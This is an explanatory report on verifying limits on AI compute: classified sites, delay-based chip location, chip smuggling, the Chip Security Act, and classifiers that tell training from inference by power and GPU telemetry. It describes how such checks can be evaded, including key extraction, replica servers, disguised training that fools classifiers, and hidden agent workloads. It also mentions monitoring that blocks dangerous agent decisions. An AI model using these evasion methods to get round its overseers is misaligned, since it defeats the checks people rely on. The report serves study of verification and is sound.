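Some programs are both AI and scientific simulation. The study included DeePMD, which uses a neural network to speed up simulations of molecules, and OpenFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. An operator running either one could truthfully declare that its cluster runs "scientific simulation," so the declaration would not rule out AI.

### When the site is classified

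An inspector unsure about a job on an open machine like Perlmutter could ask to see the code, but that will not be possible at Mission. Suppose an agreement forbids large training runs but lets weapons laboratories continue their simulations, since nuclear-armed states would probably refuse to join otherwise. Mission's declared use would then be legitimate, and the laboratory would have good reasons to keep inspectors out. Even the length and size of its jobs might reveal something about a warhead.

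The declared use would probably also include AI. In September 2026, NNSA's administrator, Brandon Williams, wrote in *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* (War on the Rocks) that the weapons laboratories were linking supercomputers and AI, partly to improve warhead designs. A verifier could not treat signs of AI at such a site as evidence of cheating, even if it could detect them.

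The parties could exclude the site from the agreement, much as the naval exception removes submarine fuel from nuclear safeguards. This would be simple, protect every secret at the site, and currently exempt relatively little computing power. El Capitan is equivalent to roughly 44,500 H100s, while the two largest AI data centres have the equivalent of 2.1 million, according to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026). But if the agreement stopped large training runs everywhere else, El Capitan would give the state a considerable advantage. An exclusion without a limit would also let the state lawfully install many more chips there, and its rivals would demand the same right.

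A cap on the site's total arithmetic speed would prevent that growth. A limit on the number of chips would soon become ineffective, because the site could replace old chips with faster ones. Los Alamos National Laboratory expects each Rubin GPU to have more than 12 times the AI performance of the GPUs in Venado. Inspectors might estimate the site's total speed from chip deliveries and the electricity supply, which for El Capitan was about 30 megawatts during the benchmark. They would have to revise the estimate as chips became more efficient.

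The hard part is choosing the level of the cap. At the rate assumed above, El Capitan could train the 70-billion-weight model about 90 times in a year. A cap that ruled out even one such run a year would have to be below 500 chips, about 1% of the machine, and no weapons laboratory would accept that. A realistic cap could exclude only much larger runs, and it would let the laboratory do anything smaller undetected.

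Inspectors could also check only the boundary, by recording the chips that enter and leave and examining the cables that cross the fence. This would help them detect diversion. It would also show whether the classified cluster was helping to train a model outside, if the two sides averaged gradients at every step, since that would send very heavy traffic across the fence. But a boundary can be hard to draw. Truthout's *Resistance Grows Against Michigan Data Center That Would Fuel Nuclear Weapons Research* describes a computing centre of almost 300,000 square feet planned by the University of Michigan and Los Alamos, with about 50,000 square feet for the university's unclassified research. Inspectors there would need separate power meters and network records for the two parts.

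Boundary checks cannot detect misuse inside the fence. They would also be unlikely to stop someone from taking out a finished model, since the 70-billion-weight model takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on a thumb-sized drive. Serving that model to millions of people would require many chips outside the fence, which inspectors could look for, but they would find nothing if the laboratory kept the model for its own researchers.

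## Verifying where a chip is

Export rules and arms-control agreements need a way to detect when chips are diverted. A verifier can send people to count the chips or check a chip's location over the internet. The United States is especially interested in remote checks because its export rules cover chips in many countries, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces them, has a small budget.

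### Timing a reply

The leading remote method is delay-based location, which relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, examined it in 2024. In outline, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* describes the following exchange:

1. A landmark server, whose position the verifier knows, sends the chip a challenge, such as a new random number.
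2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result.
3. The server checks the signature, which shows that the reply came from that particular chip. Nobody could have prepared the reply in advance, because the number was new.
4. The server converts the time between challenge and reply into a maximum distance.

If the round trip takes time $t$ and the signal travels at speed $v$, the distance $d$ between server and chip satisfies

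$$d \le \frac{vt}{2}$$

Light in a vacuum covers 300 km in a millisecond, so a round trip of one millisecond means the chip is at most 150 km away. Light in optical fibre travels at about two thirds of that speed, which lowers the limit to about 100 km.

Suppose a chip is meant to be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from a landmark in Singapore, and the round trip between the landmark and the chip takes 6 milliseconds. The chip is at most 600 km from Singapore if the signal went through fibre, and at most 900 km away even if it travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a round trip would take about 13 milliseconds even in a vacuum, and the chip can't be there. It might be in Singapore or Sumatra instead of Kuala Lumpur, but the measurement is enough for an official who only wants to know that it is not in China.

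More landmarks narrow the region. Suppose two landmarks are 500 km apart and the replies put the chip within 400 km of one and 200 km of the other. The two circles overlap in a lens about 100 km wide and 300 km long, and a third landmark off to one side would shorten the lens. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also describes software that combines all the delays to estimate the most likely position. Precision depends heavily on having a landmark nearby. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), the method located a B200 to within 79 km in a region with many servers. It located a V100, which was farther from the nearest server, only to within 298 km.

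Delay can only loosen the limit on how far away the chip could be. Signals take detours and wait in queues, and the chip needs time to sign. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the fibre limit. IAPS gives the example of a message from Moscow to New York that travels 11,050 km through several European cities, although the direct distance is about 7,500 km. The operator can also delay a reply on purpose, so a slow reply proves very little. A fast reply does prove that the chip is near, because the operator cannot make a signal arrive sooner than physics allows.

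This makes false alarms a serious problem. If the verifier assumes that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, which no operator can beat, many chips that are where their operators say they are will reply too slowly to prove it. After some experiments with real network delays, IAPS guessed that this might happen in more than half of cases. The verifier could reduce false alarms by assuming the local network's usual speed instead, but then an operator with a private, uncongested fibre line could make a chip seem closer than it is.

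The difficulty is greatest near borders. Gdańsk in Poland is about 100 km from Kaliningrad in Russia. To rule out Kaliningrad, assuming signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, a landmark in Gdańsk would need a reply within 0.67 milliseconds, including the time the chip takes to sign it.

A satellite positioning system such as GPS can be accurate to a few metres, but it is easier to fool. The chip would have to report its own position, and researchers have faked GPS signals with equipment costing about $200. The signals also rarely reach inside a data centre.

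An operator could defeat delay-based location more effectively by extracting the chip's key than by forwarding the challenge from Kuala Lumpur to a chip in Shenzhen, which would add a detectable delay. With the key, the operator could leave a cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur to sign the replies while the chip worked in Shenzhen. Scher and Thiergart regard key extraction as the main security problem. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each chip by physical characteristics of its hardware instead of a key. Their method recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

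### Registers and inspections

A timed reply is useful only if the verifier knows which chips should reply. A chip register would list each chip's identity, buyer and declared location. Scher and Thiergart would start the list at the factory, because a secret data centre may be hard to find later.

The American government has no such register. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* explains that BIS holds licence applications and export filings, which show what a company has received over the years but not what is in its data centres today. Only one class of approved foreign data centre has to keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

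The same paper rates several ways of checking location. The ratings are its authors' judgements, not measured detection rates.

| Method | Rated effectiveness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Low | Forged papers and hidden owners |
| On-site inspection | High | Cost, and convincing replicas |
| Remote video | Medium | Staged or AI-generated footage |
| Short-notice requests to return random chips | High | Burden on the operator |
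| Delay-based location | High | Little information about chips in transit or storage |

Inspectors can examine a random sample of chips instead of every chip. If an operator has replaced 1,000 of its 10,000 accelerators with replicas, a sample of 44 has a 99% chance of including at least one replica. If it has replaced only 100, the inspectors need a sample of about 450 for the same chance. Both figures assume that inspectors can recognise a replica when they examine it.

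A criminal case from 2026 shows why inspections might fail. American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, they replaced the missing servers with non-working replicas that carried the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers, and one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* adds that they allegedly used a hairdryer to remove labels. It also reports that companies often leave such inspections to local salespeople, who have an interest in selling more chips. Inspectors would do better to switch on the machines in their sample and have each chip sign a challenge, which a replica could not do.

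Seals and cameras cover the time between inspections. A seal on a server shows whether anyone has opened it, and a camera at the door can record what leaves. Both depend on a reliable first count, since a seal can't show that the hardware was a replica to begin with. Seals would cause false alarms in a working data centre, where technicians have to open servers to repair them.

### How many chips reach China

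*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two methods, one based on chips that left legal channels and the other on chips for sale in China.

The first method begins with indictments and press investigations, which together allege the diversion of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI then adjusts for false allegations and for undetected smuggling. The second adjustment is more uncertain. The true total is 1.25 times what investigators have found if they detect 80% of smuggling, and ten times if they detect 10%. Epoch AI's central guess is about 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. This method gives a median estimate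 of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

The second method multiplies the number of Chinese vendors by the number of chips each sells, both estimated from journalists' reports, and gives a median of 700,000 chips. The combined estimate averages the two methods' simulated results.

Two cases make up almost 90% of the alleged total, and neither is settled. The larger is the Super Micro case, in which prosecutors allege that $2.5 billion of servers went to a front company but explicitly trace only $510 million of them to China. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025. Nvidia's checks at Megaspeed's sites accounted for only about 86,000. An up-to-date register would have exposed the gap of 50,000 much earlier, though it would not have shown where the chips were. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them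 reached China.

Other estimates are similar. The Center for a New American Security estimated 140,000 chips for 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk later estimated a cumulative 452,000 H100-equivalents. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the ChinaTalk estimate builds on the Center's, and Epoch AI's second method draws heavily on it.

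Nvidia disputes the scale of the smuggling. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion, and in October 2026 the company called the known amount insignificant. But Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte has since confirmed that servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, reportedly found in Shanghai, were ones it had shipped to a customer in Malaysia. The total number of smuggled chips is very uncertain, but large-scale smuggling is well documented.

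### The H100 tests and Nvidia's software

Delay-based location does not necessarily require new chips. Nvidia's H100 can already sign a statement of its identity, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration on H100s, with landmark servers rented from Google's cloud. The demonstration does not show how often chips in their declared locations would fail the check across thousands of data centres, or whether the system would withstand a state trying to steal keys.

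The cost would be small compared with the value of the chips. Transformer cites IAPS estimates that the software update would cost less than $1 million and that the system would need 100 to 500 landmark servers. At about $25,000 each per year, the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Renting existing servers, as in the demonstration, might cost less.

Nvidia disclosed its own version in December 2025, optional software that customers would install to monitor their GPUs. It estimated a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* says the software could indicate which country a chip was in. Nvidia planned to offer it first for Blackwell chips and was considering older models, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. HWSW's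 *Nehezíti az Nvidia a chipcsempészek dolgát* reports that the software is open source and cannot shut down a chip. An honest company could use it to prove where its chips are, but a smuggler would not install it.

In November 2026 *MIT Technology Review* reported that Nvidia had been more positive about chip tracking in private than in public. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) and Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), which relay the story, Representative Bill Foster said Nvidia staff had told him they could of course meet the requirements of the Chip Security Act, which would mandate location checks. His recollection is weak evidence, since he co-sponsors the bill and the staff put nothing in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions.

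Nvidia's later actions are more informative. On 30 November it said it would require some foreign AI cloud companies to use the software, now called Fleet Intelligence, so that the Commerce Department could audit their chips. It said it would also inspect customers' sites after delivery. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Epoch AI's figures imply a world stock of about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the software probably covers about 1% or less of that stock.

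Accounts differ on who receives the data. According to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách*, the chip signs its readings, including network delay, and the software sends them to an Nvidia server for checking. Korea JoongAng Daily, citing TechCrunch, reports that the software gives Nvidia no data directly and cannot identify smuggled chips by itself. The difference matters because an operator that controls the reports can withhold those for missing chips.

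### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and eight House members introduced a companion bill on 15 May, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). That version would require advanced chips in two export-control categories, 3A090 and 4A090, to have a "chip security mechanism" before export. Exporters would have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The requirement would take effect 180 days after the bill became law.

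The bill does not require delay-based location. Infobae lists site inspections and sworn company statements as alternatives, and the CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, points out that inspections would suit data centres without an internet connection. The bill's effect would therefore depend on which methods the Commerce Department accepted, since a sworn statement would add little to the export documents that smugglers already falsify.

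The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Its supporters also tried to attach it to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. The House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July, eight days after a Senate vote to begin debate failed, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that by 11 November the Senate's version included the Chip Security Act, but the White House had not endorsed it.

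The Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Citing unnamed people familiar with the negotiations, Eastland reports that the last senator whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to include the Act in the final defence bill. As of 4 December 2026, congressional leaders had not released the final text and neither chamber had voted on it, so the Act was not yet law.

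Supporters and the semiconductor industry disagree first about whether the technology is ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. The CAIS Action Fund replies that trade groups want proof that the technology works globally but oppose the deployment that could provide it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* concedes that software is easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, but argues that it would still deter large smugglers, who would have to fake the location of thousands of chips. Nvidia's decision to require such software makes "infeasible" hard to defend, though "untested" is still fair for a worldwide system that people are determined to cheat.

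Critics also say that 180 days is unrealistic because major changes to a chip's design take two to three years. Supporters answer that the necessary keys are already in the chips, and IAPS has estimated that a rollout could take as little as six months. The supporters have the better argument for recent Nvidia chips, but older chips and those from other manufacturers might take longer.

The industry's other main concern is losing sales. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the export rules for weapons, and says foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites with no American parts. He fears that tracking would similarly push buyers towards Huawei, which shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026. IAPS, by contrast, predicts that reliable location checks could increase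 trade, because officials would have less need to ban sales to entire countries. Huawei's growth in China does not show whether tracking would drive buyers away, since American rules already keep Nvidia's best chips out of that market. Better evidence would come from buyers in countries such as Malaysia, who can choose between tracked American chips and Chinese ones.

### Who uses the chip, and for what

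Even if every registered chip replied on time and nobody had stolen a key, a verifier would not know about unregistered chips. An American register would not include Huawei's accelerators, or Nvidia chips smuggled out before it began. If a registered chip stopped replying, the verifier would not know whether it had broken, been switched off or left the country.

A chip's location also does not show who is using it. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* explains that some Chinese companies rent computing power from foreign data centres instead of buying chips. A user in Beijing can log in to a chip in Kuala Lumpur, and the landmark in Singapore would measure the same delay as before. Epoch AI's smuggling figures exclude this use, which American rules generally permitted at the time. The Commerce Department announced restrictions on remote access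 in November 2026.

Nor does the signed reply identify the chip's workload. On that question, a location check is no better than counting the chips.

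## What counts as a use: training, inference, science and purpose

Suppose the operator of the hall with 10,000 accelerators declares that it is adapting a 70-billion-weight language model to medical text for a hospital to use. A verifier can ask four different questions about this work, though proposals often treat them as one.

| Question | Answer in this case | What the verifier needs to know |
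|---|---|---|
| What kind of computation is running? | Training | Roughly what the chips are doing, for example from their power draw or network traffic |
| Which model and inputs does it involve? | The 70-billion-weight model and a set of medical texts | The weights, data and code, or reliable records of them |
| Does it break the agreed rule? | No, if the agreement allows this model and this much training | All of that, plus the rule and often the model's history or test results |
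| What is it for? | Helping doctors | All of that, plus the plans of the people involved |

Each question normally takes more information to answer than the one above it, with exceptions that depend on the wording of the agreement. If the agreement bans all training, the verifier only needs to know the kind of computation to tell whether the operator broke it. If it bans a purpose, as the Biological Weapons Convention does, the verifier must learn the purpose to judge compliance.

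Researchers who measure chips define the kinds of computation by what the hardware does. Kimpson counts a five-second recording as training if it contains at least one complete optimiser step, the operation that adjusts a model's weights. Some of his training runs discard every adjustment, which makes sense in a test of sensors because the chips still perform the same kind of computation. Anything that is neither training nor inference counts as non-AI work. "Science" isn't a separate category because it can involve any of the three. A scientist might simulate a molecule, train a model on proteins or ask a chatbot about either.

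Judging compliance is separate from collecting evidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes placing devices at the edge of a data centre to record fingerprints of everything that enters and leaves. A separate facility would later rerun the work to confirm that it matches the records. The legality of the work would be evaluated only after that check. The paper leaves open which workloads an agreement should allow.

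Baker and colleagues try to avoid rules about purpose by restating policy aims as measurable properties of models, data and code. If an agreement halted work on a dangerous model, the evidence of a violation would be a new model with higher performance and a suspect training history. A limit on military AI might become a limit on training with weapons data. A verifier could check such rules without knowing anyone's intentions, but Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a technical rule may not achieve the policy's aim. For example, an army might choose targets with a general model that had never been trained on weapons data.

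### Work that fits two categories

Reinforcement learning combines training and inference. The model writes several answers to each problem, a program scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per weight and training on it takes 6, so generation is a quarter of the arithmetic if the operator trains once on every answer. Its share of the time is larger because memory limits how fast the chips can generate. If they work at a fifth of their training speed while generating, generation takes about 63% of the chip-hours. If the operator also discards three in four answers before training, the share rises to 87%.

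The operator can also put generation and training on different chips. The generating chips would never perform an optimiser step, so Kimpson's definition would class their work as inference even if they spent a month generating answers for one training run. The operator might update the weights in another building that it had not declared. An agreement could count generation as training whenever the answers are used in an update, but the verifier would then have to track where the answers go after they leave the hall.

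A model that serves customers can also produce training data for its successor. At 10,000 requests a second and 500 tokens per answer, the hall generates 5 million tokens a second, or 15 trillion in about 35 days, which is as many as the 70-billion-weight model was trained on. The chips do the same work whether the operator deletes the answers or keeps them. The operator might not decide to train on them until months later, so there may be no plan for a verifier to discover while the chips are running.

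It would make more sense to apply the rule to the successor's training run and require the operator to declare the data. Baker and colleagues think a verifier could check a rule covering 90% of a frontier model's training data, but not necessarily one covering all of it, because an operator could break the stricter rule with very little computation.

AI companies commonly sell fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model with a short period of further training. Kimpson counts it as training, including low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that needs fewer resources because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Fully fine-tuning the 70-billion-weight model on a customer's 100 million tokens takes about $4.2 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, or 29 hours on one chip at the rate assumed earlier. The original training run took 150,000 times as much compute.

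A ban on all training would end the business of fine-tuning models for customers, while a ban on training above some number of FLOP would allow it. But an operator could divide a long training run into 1,000 jobs, each of which might be below the limit, describe each as fine-tuning for a customer, and start each from the weights that the previous one produced. To add up the FLOP across these jobs, the verifier would have to know which model each job started from, so even a rule about the amount of training can require information about the models.

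A university that trains a model on proteins could truthfully declare its work as training, as AI or as scientific research. Suppose the model has 3 billion weights and trains on a trillion tokens, each representing one amino acid. That takes $1.8 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, which 64 chips could finish in about eight days. Baker and colleagues would leave such a small project alone, which seems right for most universities, but they also note that small models may often be enough for narrow military applications. A protein model that helps design a medicine might also help design a toxin, and nobody could tell from the model's size which it was being used for.

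### AI research by inference alone

AI agents, models that carry out long tasks using tools such as a code editor, further complicate agreements that restrict training but allow inference. An agent that plans an experiment, writes the code and interprets the results is running inference throughout. Some of the experiments will train models, and a verifier might detect that training, but the research that makes the next large training run more efficient could be mostly inference.

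The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In September 2026 it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, "leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area the company measured. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* adds that in August about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

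That many agents could run in a hall that supposedly serves customers. If each one generated 50 tokens a second from the 70-billion-weight model, they would together produce 1.5 million tokens a second, or 30% of the hall's output at 10,000 requests a second. The speed and model size are assumptions, and agents also use a lot of computation to read. Even so, a verifier who knew only that the hall was running inference would have little chance of noticing them.

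Anthropic's figures are self-reported. The 26% also describes a share of the work, which may differ from the share of computing power. The company based it on internal records, including Slack messages, and could not have obtained it from chip readings. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) also proposes measures that depend on company records, such as the share of the research budget that goes to capital. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* warns that public evidence on the subject depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases. Outsiders may soon have better access at Anthropic. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to host evaluators from several organisations and let them see roughly what its employees see.

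Full access would not remove every ambiguity. Anthropic also estimated that about 6% of its research computing went to safety in a sample week in July. Although the company knew the most about the work, it still had to choose how to classify computing that advanced safety and capability equally. It made the cautious choice and counted all of that computing as capability.

### Why a chip reading cannot establish purpose

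The general argument is short:

1. Identical computations can serve different purposes.
2. A measurement of a chip depends only on the computation that the chip performs.
3. Therefore, a measurement of a chip cannot establish the purpose of the computation.

The conclusion follows because two purposes that lead to the same computation also lead to the same readings, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1. But readings can still be evidence of purpose, since different purposes often go with different computations. For example, a hall that serves office workers in one country should be quieter at night. If it is equally busy around the clock, it is more likely to be running research agents. This evidence isn't conclusive, and an operator could pause the agents at night to avoid suspicion.

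The word "computation" is also ambiguous. It can mean the type and amount of arithmetic, which mainly determine power readings. In that sense, an answer about football and an equally long answer about breaking into a bank's network are practically the same computation, and the first premise is plainly true. But "computation" can also include the particular numbers the chip works on, which encode the question and the answer. In that sense, the two computations are different, and anyone who could read the text could tell them apart.

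One objection is that a verifier can see purpose if it has the inputs and outputs. AI companies already classify their users' work by purpose. Anthropic sorts sessions of Claude Code, its coding agent, into nine types, such as fixing something broken or planning a change. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* suggests classifying AI companies' internal logs by research task, for example "writing experiment code". A verifier with such logs could probably find 30,000 research agents in a hall declared to be running a customer service chatbot.

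Text is better evidence of what someone is doing than of why, so the objection is right about many cases but not all. One of Anthropic's types is building something new, which could mean a hospital's booking system or a tool for attacking such a system. The full text would usually distinguish them, but an operator that expected an audit could leave out its intentions or split a forbidden project into requests that look harmless separately. Even an honest and complete record can be ambiguous, because a security researcher and a criminal can ask for the same analysis of the same software flaw. So the first premise still holds for some computations even when the verifier can read everything.

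Reading everything would also be very intrusive, because the records would contain customers' medical and legal questions, other companies' source code and the operator's unpublished research. To limit this exposure, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes giving the verifier only hashes, which are short codes calculated from the data that would no longer match if the operator altered a record. The operator would keep the records, and a secure system inside the operator's facility would examine a random sample and release only an answer in an agreed format.

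Software would still have to interpret the text, and people would have to deal with its mistakes. Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents gives some idea of the scale. Mint reports that the company analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000. A separate system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reach a human. These systems look for dangerous behaviour by agents, so a search for treaty violations might produce very different numbers. Anthropic can also open all 50 transcripts, whereas an inspector from a rival country would have to ask the operator for them, and the operator could have legitimate reasons to refuse.

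### The dispute over aggregate figures

A less intrusive verifier might ask only for totals, such as the FLOP that went into training a model or the fraction of a cluster's work that was training. Cankaya expects such figures to be too coarse to catch covert development. He gives examples of rules that the United States and China might agree on:

- Developers keep their models' written reasoning readable enough for humans to monitor.
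- They report AI systems during and after training.
- They deploy only approved systems, even inside their own companies.
- Nobody uses AI for listed purposes, such as fraud or covert influence campaigns.

Compute totals reveal little about how the compute was used. Suppose an operator declares a training run of $10^{25}$ FLOP, but only half of that trained the declared model and the other half trained an unreported one. The total and the split between training and inference are both still correct. Cankaya considers the hardest violation to be running an approved model for a forbidden purpose, which might not change the totals.

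He therefore wants evidence that identifies every forward pass. In principle, a verifier could use that evidence to check almost any rule. This requirement is his untested judgement of what verification will need. He presents the paper as a working draft and asks readers whether it is too ambitious.

The main reasons to start with a simple split into training, inference and non-AI work are practical. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) points out that many proposals assume somebody can make this split. GPUs already report readings that contain no customer's text, and classifiers can sort them with few errors when operators aren't disguising their work. Cankaya's system, by contrast, would need network taps, a secure auditing facility and continuous physical monitoring before it could check anything. If a hall had declared only inference, a classifier result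 of "possibly training" would be reason enough to send inspectors, even without proof of a violation. Publicly funded clusters that train open models have fewer secrets to protect, so they could start publishing labelled readings for researchers to test.

For a ban on large training runs, the simple split is the better place to start because it addresses the right question and reveals much less about the operator. It would do little to enforce a list of approved models or forbidden purposes. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists a system's uses at inference time separately from the size of its computing resources, and a verifier could know the size precisely without learning anything about the uses.

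The distinction between training and inference will also become less useful if more AI development takes the form of inference. Generating answers for reinforcement learning, producing training data with a served model and running 30,000 research agents would all be permitted as inference. Scher and Thiergart concentrated on the first long training run, but they expected that agreements might later have to cover inference and the training that follows that run. A verifier who finds only inference in the hall has good evidence that those chips aren't doing a large training run, but would still need to know which model was running and where its answers went.

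## Telling workloads apart by power and chip readings

Training takes more energy than inference on the same text, and in a large cluster it makes power demand rise and fall about once a second. A verifier can look for both signs without access to the operator's data or code. Researchers published several tests of this approach in 2026, most on a single chip, a single server or a simulated data centre.

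### Energy and rhythm

Training on a token takes roughly three times as much energy as reading it during inference, because training adds a backward pass. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* treats this as a physical limit on how well training can be disguised, since an operator who leaves out the backward pass is no longer training the model. But a power meter does not measure how many tokens a chip processes, and a chip that reads three pages of prompts uses about as much energy as one that trains on a single page.

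A verifier also cannot tell training from other work just by how hard a chip is working. The same paper measured the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic in 286 configurations of non-training workloads on an H100. In 35% of them, the ratio fell within the range typical of training. A verifier therefore has to look at how the readings change over time.

During training, a single chip's current dips briefly while the optimiser updates the weights, because the update mostly moves data in and out of memory. Inference has no such update. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found that training was easiest to recognise by this dip.

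In a cluster, the chips also have to stop at every step to combine their gradients. They all compute and then wait for data at the same times, so the whole cluster's power rises and falls. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses a drop of about 30%, based on published measurements. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, so 10,000 of them draw 7 megawatts at full power, and a 30% drop is about 2 megawatts.

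If the same chips served customers as 1,250 separate nodes, each node's power would fluctuate too, but at unrelated times, so most of the fluctuations would cancel out. Independent swings of 30% per node would typically add up to only about 60 kilowatts for the whole hall.

### Nine readings from the chip

Nvidia's GPUs report readings about themselves through a standard software interface. In the telemetry paper, Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari used nine of these readings, taken once a second. The readings cover how busy the chip and its memory are, how much memory the program occupies, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data going to and from the host computer.

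Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training and 352 were inference. In the other 185, the chip was either idle or doing other work, such as simulations, video rendering or cryptocurrency mining. In 421 of the training runs, they tried to disguise what the chip was doing.

The researchers divided each run into 30-second windows, starting every 15 seconds, and calculated 166 statistics for each window, such as the average power and whether any pattern repeated. A random forest, a set of decision trees that vote on the answer, then labelled each window. They put all the windows from a run in either the training data or the test data, so the classifier was never tested on a run it had learned from.

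The classifier labelled 98.2% of windows correctly. It caught 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others as training. After learning from eight of the GPU models, it correctly labelled more than 99% of undisguised work on the ninth.

Disguised training was harder to catch. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented new disguises and then retrained the classifier on them. The classifier always recognised types of disguise it had been trained on. For types it had not seen, average accuracy was 95.2%, or 92.2% if the average includes disguises designed by studying the classifier. It caught 87% of one family of these classifier-based disguises and 43% of the other.

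The 43% figure applies only if the verifier has already retrained its classifier on similar disguises. These disguises were designed to beat an earlier version of the classifier, and they escaped it up to 94% of the time. A verifier would therefore have to keep its classifier secret and keep inventing disguises to train it on, since a real operator will not supply examples.

Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight GPUs, all in one node. Their classifier caught at least 99.6% of disguised training that used several GPUs, which is encouraging because frontier training needs thousands. They think training across many nodes will probably remain highly distinctive because of its network traffic, but they have not tested this. Their results also assume that the operator cannot forge the readings.

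### Eighty-eight false alarms a day

A day has 2,880 half-minute windows, so at a false-alarm rate of 3.06%, a compliant chip would trigger about 88 false alarms a day. The hall's 10,000 chips would trigger about 880,000.

A single flag is weak evidence. Training windows raise a flag 98.9% of the time and other windows 3.06% of the time, so a flag multiplies the odds of training by about 32. But if only one chip in 10,000 is secretly being used for training, more than 99% of flags still come from chips that aren't.

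A verifier could pool the windows and count each chip's flags over a day. If the errors were independent, the daily number of false alarms on a compliant chip would stay close to 88, with a standard deviation of about 9. The verifier could then ignore every chip with fewer than 150 flags a day and would almost never accuse a compliant one. A chip that trained all day in the disguise that is hardest to detect would raise more than 1,200 flags, and an hour of undisguised training would be enough to pass 150.

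The errors are not independent. A chip that serves the same model all day gives similar readings all day, so a classifier that mistakes them for training once will probably do so again an hour later. The 3.06% comes from 537 runs that were not training. The classifier may have misread every run occasionally, or it may have misread about 16 runs from start to finish. If the second is closer to the truth, about 300 of the hall's chips would raise alarms all day and the rest would raise none. Pooling would then make the verifier more confident that those 300 chips were training when they were not.

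Rahman and Tajdari found that lengthening the window from five seconds to up to two minutes raised accuracy from 98.15% to at most 99.0%. If random noise caused most of the errors, the extra data should have removed more of them. It seems more likely that certain programs look like training.

Errors can also affect many chips at once. If the 10,000 accelerators are all running the same software, one misleading program could set off false alarms across the hall.

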